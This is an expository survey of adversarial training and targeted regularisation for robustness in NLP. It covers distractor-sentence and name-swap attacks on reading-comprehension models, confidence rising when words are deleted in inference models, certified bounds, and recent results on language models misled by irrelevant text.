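# Adversarial training versus targeted regularisation for robustness in natural language processing

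## Two ways to train a language model for robustness

In natural language processing (NLP), a model is robust if its outputs remain correct when someone rewords, misspells, cuts or otherwise alters its inputs. Many models that score well on ordinary test data are not robust. A classifier that labels a film review correctly may switch to the opposite label when someone replaces one word with a synonym, and a question-answering system may give the same confident answer after someone changes the meaning of the question.

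Researchers have mostly tried to train such faults away in two ways. Adversarial training searches for altered inputs that the current model handles badly and trains the model on them. Targeted regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises one specific behaviour, such as growing more confident when words are removed from the input. Many methods do both, and the same procedure can go by either name.

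### Probabilities, losses and perturbations

A classifier takes a text and assigns each possible label a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sentiment classifier has two labels, positive and negative. A classifier for natural language inference reads two sentences and has three labels, for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The prediction is the label with the highest probability, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence.

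Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to make a loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6. Ideally, the modeller would minimise the average loss over all the text that the model might receive, but nobody can compute that average. The modeller instead minimises the average over a finite training set and assumes that later inputs will come from the same source (Michel, 2021, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*), but altered inputs break this assumption.

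A perturbation is a change to an input, such as a swapped word, a deleted word, an added sentence or a typing error. Much of the theory comes from work on images, which are easy to perturb because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the gradient of the loss shows in which direction to shift it. Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by tiny amounts in the same way. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, though a shifted vector no longer corresponds to any word. Readers also notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) remark in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, and changing a word may change the meaning.

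Another difficulty, which Michel stresses, is that there is no standard measure of how far apart two sentences are in meaning. A researcher working with images can allow every change below a certain size, but one working with text has to build the set of allowed changes, for instance from lists of similar words. Such sets are imperfect and enormous. When Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let each word of a film review be replaced by one of a few similar words, the median review had 10<sup>31</sup> variants.

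### The objective of adversarial training

The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\delta$ a perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations. Addition isn't defined for words, so for text $x+\delta$ means "$x$ after an allowed change".

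The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change to the input that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed inputs. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of training examples, the algorithm attacks the current model, replaces the original inputs with the damaging ones and takes an ordinary training step. It then attacks again, because the model has changed and the previous worst inputs may no longer be the worst.

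If the inner maximum were exact, a low enough value would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the model, but a search finds only a candidate for the maximum. For images, Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust their search, projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. That evidence does not apply to a search through word lists. Such searches are also slow, and Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because running a search at every training step would have taken too long.

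### The objective of targeted regularisation

Regularisation leaves the ordinary loss in place and adds to it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, R(\theta,x,x')\big]$$

$L$ is again the task loss, now computed on the unaltered input. The penalty $R$ is zero when the model behaves as its designers want and grows as the model departs from that behaviour. $x'$ is a perturbed version of $x$, which only some penalties need. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

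The penalty is targeted because $R$ is defined in terms of a specific fault. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1, is general regularisation because it restrains the model everywhere. Entropy regularisation, which penalises confident predictions of any kind, is also general. General regularisation can still reduce a particular fault by accident, so researchers often include it as a baseline.

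Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because, as *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes, too large a weight can harm accuracy on ordinary inputs and too small a weight has little effect. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple example in which accuracy and robustness conflict completely. They divided a line into short segments whose correct labels alternate, and let the attacker move any point by the length of one segment. A classifier that has learned the labels perfectly makes no errors without an attack but gets every point wrong under attack, because a point with the other label is always within reach. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it does better than the perfect classifier under attack. Zhang and colleagues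 also showed that the error under attack is exactly the ordinary error plus the share of correctly classified points that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training objective has one term for each part, and the weight sets the balance between them.

### How the inputs are found and what the penalty measures

The two formulas differ in how the method finds its perturbed inputs and in what it penalises on them. A designer can choose each separately.

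Sampling inputs at random or by a fixed rule, which is data augmentation, takes the least computation. Searching for inputs against the current model takes more but usually finds worse cases. Miyato and colleagues explain that, for embeddings, a random shift in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises, so it barely affects the loss. On film reviews, all their searched variants beat all their random ones. However, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, found random sampling the better defence. The remaining option is to compute a bound that covers all the allowed inputs at once, which may overestimate the worst case but, unlike a search, cannot underestimate it. Interval bound propagation (IBP), for example, does this by pushing lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer.

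The simplest quantity to penalise is the task loss on the perturbed input, which requires a correct label for that input. A method can instead penalise any change in the output between $x$ and $x'$, which requires no label. It can also penalise violations of a specification, which is a relation that the outputs must satisfy over a set of inputs. Or it can act inside the network, for example by pulling the embeddings of synonyms together.

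Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, combined an adversarial search with a targeted penalty. One of their rules is that contradiction runs both ways: if sentence $a$ contradicts sentence $b$, then $b$ contradicts $a$. Their penalty for a pair of sentences is

$$R = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{contradiction}\mid a,b) - p(\text{contradiction}\mid b,a)\big)$$

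and their algorithm edits sentences to make $R$ as large as possible, while a language model screens out implausible text. Training then minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty on the sentences found. The search is as adversarial as that of Mądry and colleagues, yet the method needs no labels for the new sentences, because the model's two answers conflict whatever the truth is. The paper calls the procedure both "adversarial regularisation" and "adversarial training".

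Two 2020 papers with Welbl as first author use "adversarial training" to mean different things. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a search over word deletions that penalises rises in confidence, whereas the reading-comprehension paper uses it for a search over altered questions with the ordinary task loss and a "no answer" label.

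| Work | How it finds perturbed inputs | What it penalises on them | The authors' name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | gradient search | task loss, original label | adversarial training |
| Miyato and colleagues, label-free version | gradient search on embeddings | change of output | virtual adversarial training, "a regularization method" |
| Zhang and colleagues | gradient search | change of output | adversarial training with "regularization for robustness" |
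| Minervini and Riedel | search over edited sentences | broken logical rule | adversarial regularisation, adversarial training |
| Welbl and colleagues, altered questions | search over word swaps | task loss, "no answer" label | adversarial training |
| Welbl and colleagues, deleted words | search over deletions | rise in confidence | adversarial training |
| Jia and colleagues | bound over all word swaps | upper limit on task loss | certifiably robust training |

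Surveys also disagree about whether regularisation is a form of adversarial training. Goyal and colleagues classify data augmentation, regularisation and virtual adversarial training as adversarial training, while *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* treats regularisation and adversarial training as separate families. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, accurately describes the method of Zhang and colleagues as "regularized adversarial training".

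### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment model gives a favourable review a 0.80 probability of being positive, which is the correct label. Replacing a few words with randomly chosen synonyms lowers the probability to 0.60. A search over synonyms then finds a version that lowers it to 0.30, which flips the prediction to negative.

| Input | Probability of the correct label | Task loss | Squared difference from the original |
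|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Random variant | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Worst variant found | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.25 |

Data augmentation would train on the loss of 0.51, and adversarial training as formulated by Mądry and colleagues would train on the loss of 1.20. A method that combines the same search with a penalty on the squared difference would minimise 0.22 + 0.25λ, where λ is the penalty weight. This gives 0.47 when λ is 1 and 1.22 when λ is 4. If a bound proved only that no variant's probability falls below 0.15, training on the bound would use a loss of 1.90, although perhaps no real sentence has a loss that high.

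At a weight of 4, the penalised total almost equals the adversarial loss, but the two train the model differently. The adversarial loss falls only if the 0.30 on the perturbed sentence rises. The penalty also falls if the 0.80 on the original drops, and it would be zero if the model gave 0.30 to both sentences and got both wrong. Only the task loss on the original counteracts this. Miyato and colleagues prevent it in their own output penalty by treating the prediction on the original as a constant, so the penalty can change only the prediction on the perturbed input.

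### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity

The example shows oversensitivity, in which the prediction changes although the meaning stays the same. Jia and colleagues report a real case in which a normally trained model classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

Undersensitivity is the opposite fault. The input loses or changes its meaning, but the model makes the same prediction, sometimes with more confidence. Welbl and colleagues asked a question-answering model what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, and it correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When they altered the question so that the passage no longer answered it, the model gave the same answer with 99% confidence. Both faults persist in larger systems. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites studies in which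 large language models changed their responses because of typing errors or irrelevant additions, and others in which they performed well even when the prompt was irrelevant or misleading.

Which penalties make sense depends on this distinction. Penalising changes in output suits oversensitivity, but on the altered Fort Caroline question it would reward the mistake it ought to remove. Welbl and colleagues could use the task loss there because they had a label to train towards, "no answer". This loss pushes a confidently wrong model strongly towards that label. If the model gives San Mateo a probability of 99%, at most 1% is left for "no answer", so the loss is at least 4.6.

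Deleted words are harder, because often nobody can say what the right prediction would be. Losing "the" should change little, while losing "not" may reverse the meaning. Welbl and colleagues therefore asked only that deletion should never raise the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$P(\hat{y}\mid x') \le P(\hat{y}\mid x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ obtained by deleting words from } x$$

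where $\hat{y}$ is the label that the model predicts on the full text. For a rise from 98% to 99%, a penalty equal to the excess would be a mere 0.01. A specification can thus do without labels, but it may ask for much less than a label does.

### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack has searched for a damaging perturbation. Verified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the specification is proven to hold under every allowed perturbation. For oversensitivity, the specification usually requires the prediction to stay the same under any meaning-preserving change, as in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). For deletions, the specification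 is the inequality above, and an attack succeeds when it finds a shortened text that violates it.

Robustness is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on this share, since a better search might find damaging changes that the attack missed. Verified accuracy gives a lower bound, since a proof may fail even when no damaging change exists. On film reviews, Jia and colleagues measured 89% clean accuracy for a normally trained network, 7.9% under attack and 0.1% verified. After training on a bound, the same kind of network had 81% clean accuracy, eight points lower, but scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% verified, so its robustness is known to within a point. With data augmentation, the network scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% verified, so its robustness could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

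Bounds also tend to loosen as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not report a verified figure for IBP on BERT, a widely used language model, because the intervals were too wide to use.

A robustness certificate covers only the types of change assumed in its proof. *CERT-ED* (2024) points out that a certificate against word substitution no longer applies if a single word is inserted. Adversarial training has a similar limit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training models that score texts against word swaps or embedding shifts did not reliably help against inserted content.

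## Reading comprehension with added sentences and altered questions

In a reading-comprehension test, a model must find the answer to a question in a given passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a standard test of this kind, contains over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In its first version, every answer is a run of words in the paragraph. Researchers score predictions by exact match or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos", the prediction "Broncos" contains no wrong words but only half of the right ones, so its F1 is 67%.

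By 2017 the best system scored 84.7% F1, close to the human score of 91.2%. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether such systems did more than match keywords. They added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged.

### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

Their attack, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

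1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list with one entry for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
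3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang examined the failures of their four main models and found that 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. Human F1 fell much less, from 92.6% to 89.2%, when the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved versions.

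This is a case of oversensitivity, because the model's prediction changes although the correct answer does not. But Jia and Liang argued that the underlying weakness is closer to the opposite fault, which they called "overstability", because the model treats a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Overstability also explains why short questions were safer. Changing one word may leave almost no matching words in a short question but still leaves many in a long one.

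### Training on the added sentences

Running the full attack on every training example would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used only its first three steps to write one raw sentence per example. They kept the original answer as the label and trained BiDAF, one of the sixteen models, on the original and extended paragraphs together. This was data augmentation, because a fixed rule produced the sentences.

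| Training data | F1 on original paragraphs | F1 on AddSent | F1 on AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| SQuAD and added sentences | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod makes two small changes to AddSent. It puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Adversarial training raised F1 by 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang inferred that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The experiment became the standard early example in NLP of a model overfitting to the attack in its training data.

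Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, blamed regularities in the training data. If the distracting sentence always comes last, a model can skip the last sentence with little loss of accuracy. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger model on data containing 20% such examples and compared it with the same model trained on AddSent examples.

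| Training data | Original | AddSent (sentence last) | Sentence first | Sentence at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Most of the gain came from the random position. When Wang and Bansal kept the random position but went back to a fixed set of fake answers, the model still scored 73.7 on AddSentMod.

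After training with AddSentDiverse, the model still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on the original paragraphs, and it had lost about a point on the originals. Wang and Bansal suspected that it could not recognise antonyms, because word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in similar contexts. They therefore gave the model two extra inputs for each word in the question and paragraph, marking whether a synonym or an antonym of it appeared in the other text. Together with AddSentDiverse, these inputs raised F1 on AddSent to 78.9 and recovered nearly all of the loss on the originals. Without the added training sentences, they raised AddSent F1 only from 42.5 to 44.6, presumably because ordinary SQuAD questions rarely require a model to notice an antonym. In a third of the remaining errors, the model still took its answer from the added sentence,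 mainly where the attack had swapped a name.

These tests all add a single sentence of the AddSent type. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, trained RoBERTa, a later language model, with AddSentDiverse and then tested it on other changes. With two distracting sentences instead of one, training raised F1 from 45.3 to 76.5. With a reworded question, it raised F1 only from 43.7 to 45.2. In another test, they added a distracting sentence and deleted the sentence containing the answer, so the correct response was that the passage has no answer. Training lowered F1 on this test from 77.8 to 70.9.

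### Questions with a swapped name

SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds more than 50,000 questions that their passages do not answer, so that models can learn to predict "no answer". Welbl and colleagues tested whether models trained on it still give the same answer when a single name in the question changes. One question asks when the United States withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. When they replaced the United States with Tuvalu, BERT gave the same answer with higher confidence.

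To find such questions, they first collected names from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training set, on average 5,126 for each type, such as people or places. Their search swaps a name in the question for up to $\eta$ random names of the same type and runs the model on each new question. It scores each question by

$$\Delta = P(\hat{y}\mid x') - P(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the original question $x$, and $x'$ is the altered question. The search keeps the five highest-scoring questions and alters them again, up to $\rho$ times, but stops as soon as it finds a positive $\Delta$. It therefore needs at most $5\rho\eta$ runs of the model, or 7,680 with $\eta=256$ and $\rho=6$. The search doesn't count cases where the model keeps its answer with slightly lower confidence, so it underestimates how often the model ignores the change.

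At that budget the search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered. Some successes are not real errors, because a swap can produce nonsense or leave the correct answer unchanged. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks and judged that 84 of the altered questions should have a different answer or none. They also tried swapping other words for words of the same part of speech. These attacks succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51 of 100 were valid, so they swapped names for the rest of the study. RoBERTa, trained on the same questions, had an error rate of 34.5%.

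Training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had already helped models resist the attack. With a much smaller budget of one swap and 32 candidates, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions for a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and on 70% for one trained on the first version. However, the latter model had no way to decline to answer, so it could hardly respond correctly to an unanswerable question.

### Training on altered questions

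Both defences that Welbl and colleagues tried use the same loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\Omega) + 0.25\,L(\Omega')$$

$\Omega$ is the ordinary training data, $\Omega'$ is a set of altered questions that all carry the label NoAnswer, and $L$ is the usual task loss. The weight of 0.25 worked best of the eight values they tried, from 0 to 2. Data augmentation and adversarial training used the same penalty and differed only in how the inputs were found. For data augmentation they swapped names at random, and for adversarial training they ran the search against the current model throughout training, with one swap and 32 candidates.

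They then attacked the trained models with $\eta=256$, first with the collection of names used in training and then with one that shared no names with it. They repeated the experiment with a smaller BERT on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles.

| Measure, in % | Standard training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 2.0** | | | |
| Error rate under attack, training names | 54.7 | 18.9 | 28.3 |
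| Error rate under attack, held-out names | 51.7 | 20.7 | 23.8 |
| F1 on answerable questions | 77.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| F1 on unanswerable questions | 76.0 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| **NewsQA** | | | |
| Error rate under attack, training names | 37.3 | 20.8 | 29.1 |
| Error rate under attack, held-out names | 36.2 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| F1 on answerable questions | 53.1 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| F1 on unanswerable questions | 61.6 | 62.1 | 67.1 |

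With data augmentation, overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5 because a loss of 4.9 points on answerable questions offset a gain of 4.7 points on unanswerable ones.

The protection carried over to new names, but new names are an easier test than AddSentMod was for Jia and Liang's model, because the search had not changed. AddSent is a better test, since BERT trained with random name swaps had never trained on a distracting sentence. It scored 70.3 F1 on AddSent, against 66.0 without the swaps. Training on altered questions therefore helped somewhat against added sentences, whereas in Maharana and Bansal's experiment, training on added sentences made the model worse at detecting when an answer was missing.

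Welbl and colleagues also tested whether the training stops models from relying on shortcuts. They trained BERT on questions whose paragraphs contain only one possible answer of the right type, such as a "how many" question about a paragraph with a single number. A model can answer these by picking out the number, without reading the rest of the question. At test time the paragraphs contained several candidates. Training with random name swaps raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. The 10.9-point gain for numbers is large, but a model trained on data without this bias scored 80.5, so the swaps recovered about a third of the F1 lost to the bias.

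### Why random swaps beat the search

Adversarial training did worse than random perturbation on both datasets, although it is supposed to do better because it finds harder cases. Welbl and colleagues suggested that the model may have overfitted to the attacks on its training set. If it had overfitted to particular names, its error rate should have risen when the names were new. Instead, the error rate fell from 28.3% to 23.8% on SQuAD 2.0 and barely changed on NewsQA. The model may still have overfitted to the training questions.

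The number of altered questions may matter more. When the search found no attack, the training procedure used another ordinary example. A search with one swap and 32 candidates succeeds on about a third of questions against a model with standard training, and on fewer as the model improves. Random swapping produces an altered question every time, so the model with data augmentation probably saw at least three times as many altered questions with the NoAnswer label as the model trained with the search.

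The search was also weak. It made one swap and stopped at the first rise in confidence, however small, whereas the attack at test time could make up to six swaps and try eight times as many names at each step. Searching also offered less benefit here than with the embedding shifts that Miyato and colleagues studied. A random shift of an embedding barely affects the loss, but a random change of name usually makes the question unanswerable, so the loss is already high if the model still answers.

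Data augmentation might also have protected the model better only because it made the model more likely to predict "no answer", which would make it harder to attack. The SQuAD 2.0 figures fit this explanation, but the NewsQA figures do not. On NewsQA, adversarial training rather than data augmentation lowered F1 on answerable questions and raised it on unanswerable ones, yet data augmentation still gave better protection. Because Welbl and colleagues did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of altered questions, their result is weak evidence on whether searching is generally worse than sampling.

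### What the label teaches

Jia and Liang's training sentences and Welbl and colleagues' training questions both contain swapped names, but the labels differ. In Jia and Liang's data, the paragraph still contained the correct answer, so the label was the original answer, and the model could match it by ignoring the last sentence. Welbl and colleagues' questions were labelled NoAnswer, so the model had to give up an answer it would otherwise have kept, and the changed name was the main clue that it should.

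Maharana and Bansal show how much the label matters. Training with AddSentDiverse alone lowered F1 on passages without their answer sentence to 70.9. When they trained instead on a mixture of attacks that included such passages, marked as unanswerable, F1 rose to 91.4. The mixture lowered F1 on the original questions from 81.2 to 78.8, and they could reverse this drop only by searching for better proportions of the attacks.

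The NoAnswer label has a shortcut of its own, since a model can lower its loss on altered questions by declining more questions of every kind. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found an extreme form of this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount $c$ in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". In a maze task, standard methods ended up always choosing the fallback for every value of $c$ they tried from 0.3 upwards, and almost never chose it at 0.1. Once a model nearly always makes the same choice, the gradient that could change its behaviour shrinks almost to nothing. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

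$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ that of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes less likely, so a model that always falls back still has a strong reason to change. On problems from a mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

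### Altered questions and distractors in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since become much better at SQuAD 2.0. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) measured exact-match scores of 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without any training on the dataset, and 94.2% for a Llama model fine-tuned on it. The BERT model that Welbl and colleagues attacked had scored 73.0%. However, these scores are for the dataset's own questions, not for questions chosen by a search to fool the model.

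Sekharan and colleagues also asked another language model to judge the wrong answers, showing it the passage and the question but not the official label. It accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini had given to questions labelled unanswerable. Many of the labels may be debatable, or the judge may have overlooked the same details that Claude and Gemini did, such as a changed name. Sekharan and colleagues do not claim that the labels are wrong.

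Riddles provide stronger evidence that models still overlook changes. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the largest. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, so their results may not hold for models that work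 through a problem before answering.

Other tests had similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that models usually keep their old reasoning when someone alters a familiar puzzle. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) found that six models often ignored edits that changed the meaning of a programming task.

Extended reasoning does not necessarily help a model decline to answer when it should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% less likely on average to decline when they should, and some models gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal representations indicate when a problem has no solution,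 but their answers fail to reflect this. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old.

Distracting text also remains a problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write misleading passages for each question in eleven datasets, much as AddSent writes a misleading sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and its score on one dataset of questions that require several documents fell from 84 to 33. A random document lowered the average only to 70.8. The effect also depends on the task. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that as irrelevant text accumulates, models stay fairly reliable at locating a single passage, as in SQuAD, but decline much more on questions that combine several facts.

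In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text lowers accuracy in five smaller open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before a question about the capital of Germany lowers the score for "Berlin", although the sentence suggests no other city. Part of the effect comes from a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. When the extra sentence is present, these heads add less support for the correct answer from the question itself. Blocking attention to the added text in about ten heads per model (roughly 1%) recovered 57% of the lost accuracy without any training.

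Training models to ignore irrelevant text has had mixed results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, says that irrelevant documents lowered its scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context cut the drop to 10%. This is data augmentation, and the distractors in the test were much like those in training. Lee and colleagues used a wider range of tests, including mathematics and tool use, and found that fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples with distractors lowered its average score on misleading passages from 24.6 to 16.7, because the model lost existing abilities. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information during reasoning raised it to 33.4.

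## Inference models that grow more confident when words are deleted

Deleting a word from a model's input only removes information, whereas swapping a name changes the question. After a deletion, the model should usually become less confident in its prediction, yet many models become more confident. Researchers have studied this form of undersensitivity mostly in natural language inference, where each input is a premise followed by a hypothesis. They usually use the SNLI and MNLI datasets, of which MNLI has the longer premises.

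### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, exposed the fault by deleting the words that mattered least to a prediction. They defined the importance of a word $x_i$ as the confidence that the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i) = P(\hat{y}\mid x) - P(\hat{y}\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction on the full input $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. Computing this directly takes one run of the model per word, so they estimated all the values at once from the gradient. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance of the others, and repeats this until the next deletion would change the prediction. A beam search, which follows several orders of deletion in parallel, finds even shorter inputs.

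*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* shortened only the question in SQuAD and only the hypothesis in SNLI. On average, 2.27 words of the question or 1.50 words of the hypothesis were enough to preserve the prediction. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, about a passage that gives the practice grounds of both teams. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, which made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 90% through four more deletions.

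People could make little sense of the reduced inputs. On SNLI pairs labelled as entailment, crowdworkers' accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. They also showed almost no preference between the reduced inputs and randomly shortened ones of the same length. However, when Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time.

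### Rewarding uncertainty on reduced inputs

Their remedy uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same. With three labels, the maximum is 1.10. They fine-tuned each model to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta,x,y)\;-\;\lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(P(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

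where $L$ is the task loss on ordinary examples, $H$ is the entropy, and $\tilde{x}$ runs over the reduced inputs. The minus sign means that the loss falls as the model becomes less certain about them. For SQuAD and SNLI, $\lambda$ was 0.001.

Like adversarial training, the method finds its inputs by searching against the model, but it searches only once, before fine-tuning. The penalty also makes the model more sensitive to changes in its input, whereas adversarial training normally makes it less sensitive.

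Fine-tuning left accuracy on SNLI at 85.7% and raised it slightly on SQuAD, from 77.4% to 78.0%. The average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.27 words to 4.97, and people's F1 on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with 52% confidence. The reduced SNLI hypotheses lengthened less, from 1.50 words to 2.20. As a control, Feng and colleagues applied the same penalty to inputs randomly shortened to the same lengths, and it made no difference. Searching for the inputs was therefore necessary here, unlike with the name swaps in reading comprehension, perhaps because the model is seldom overconfident on a random fragment.

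Pretraining on large amounts of text did not remove the fault. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of SQuAD cases. In 40% of cases, the reduction could delete the entire question.

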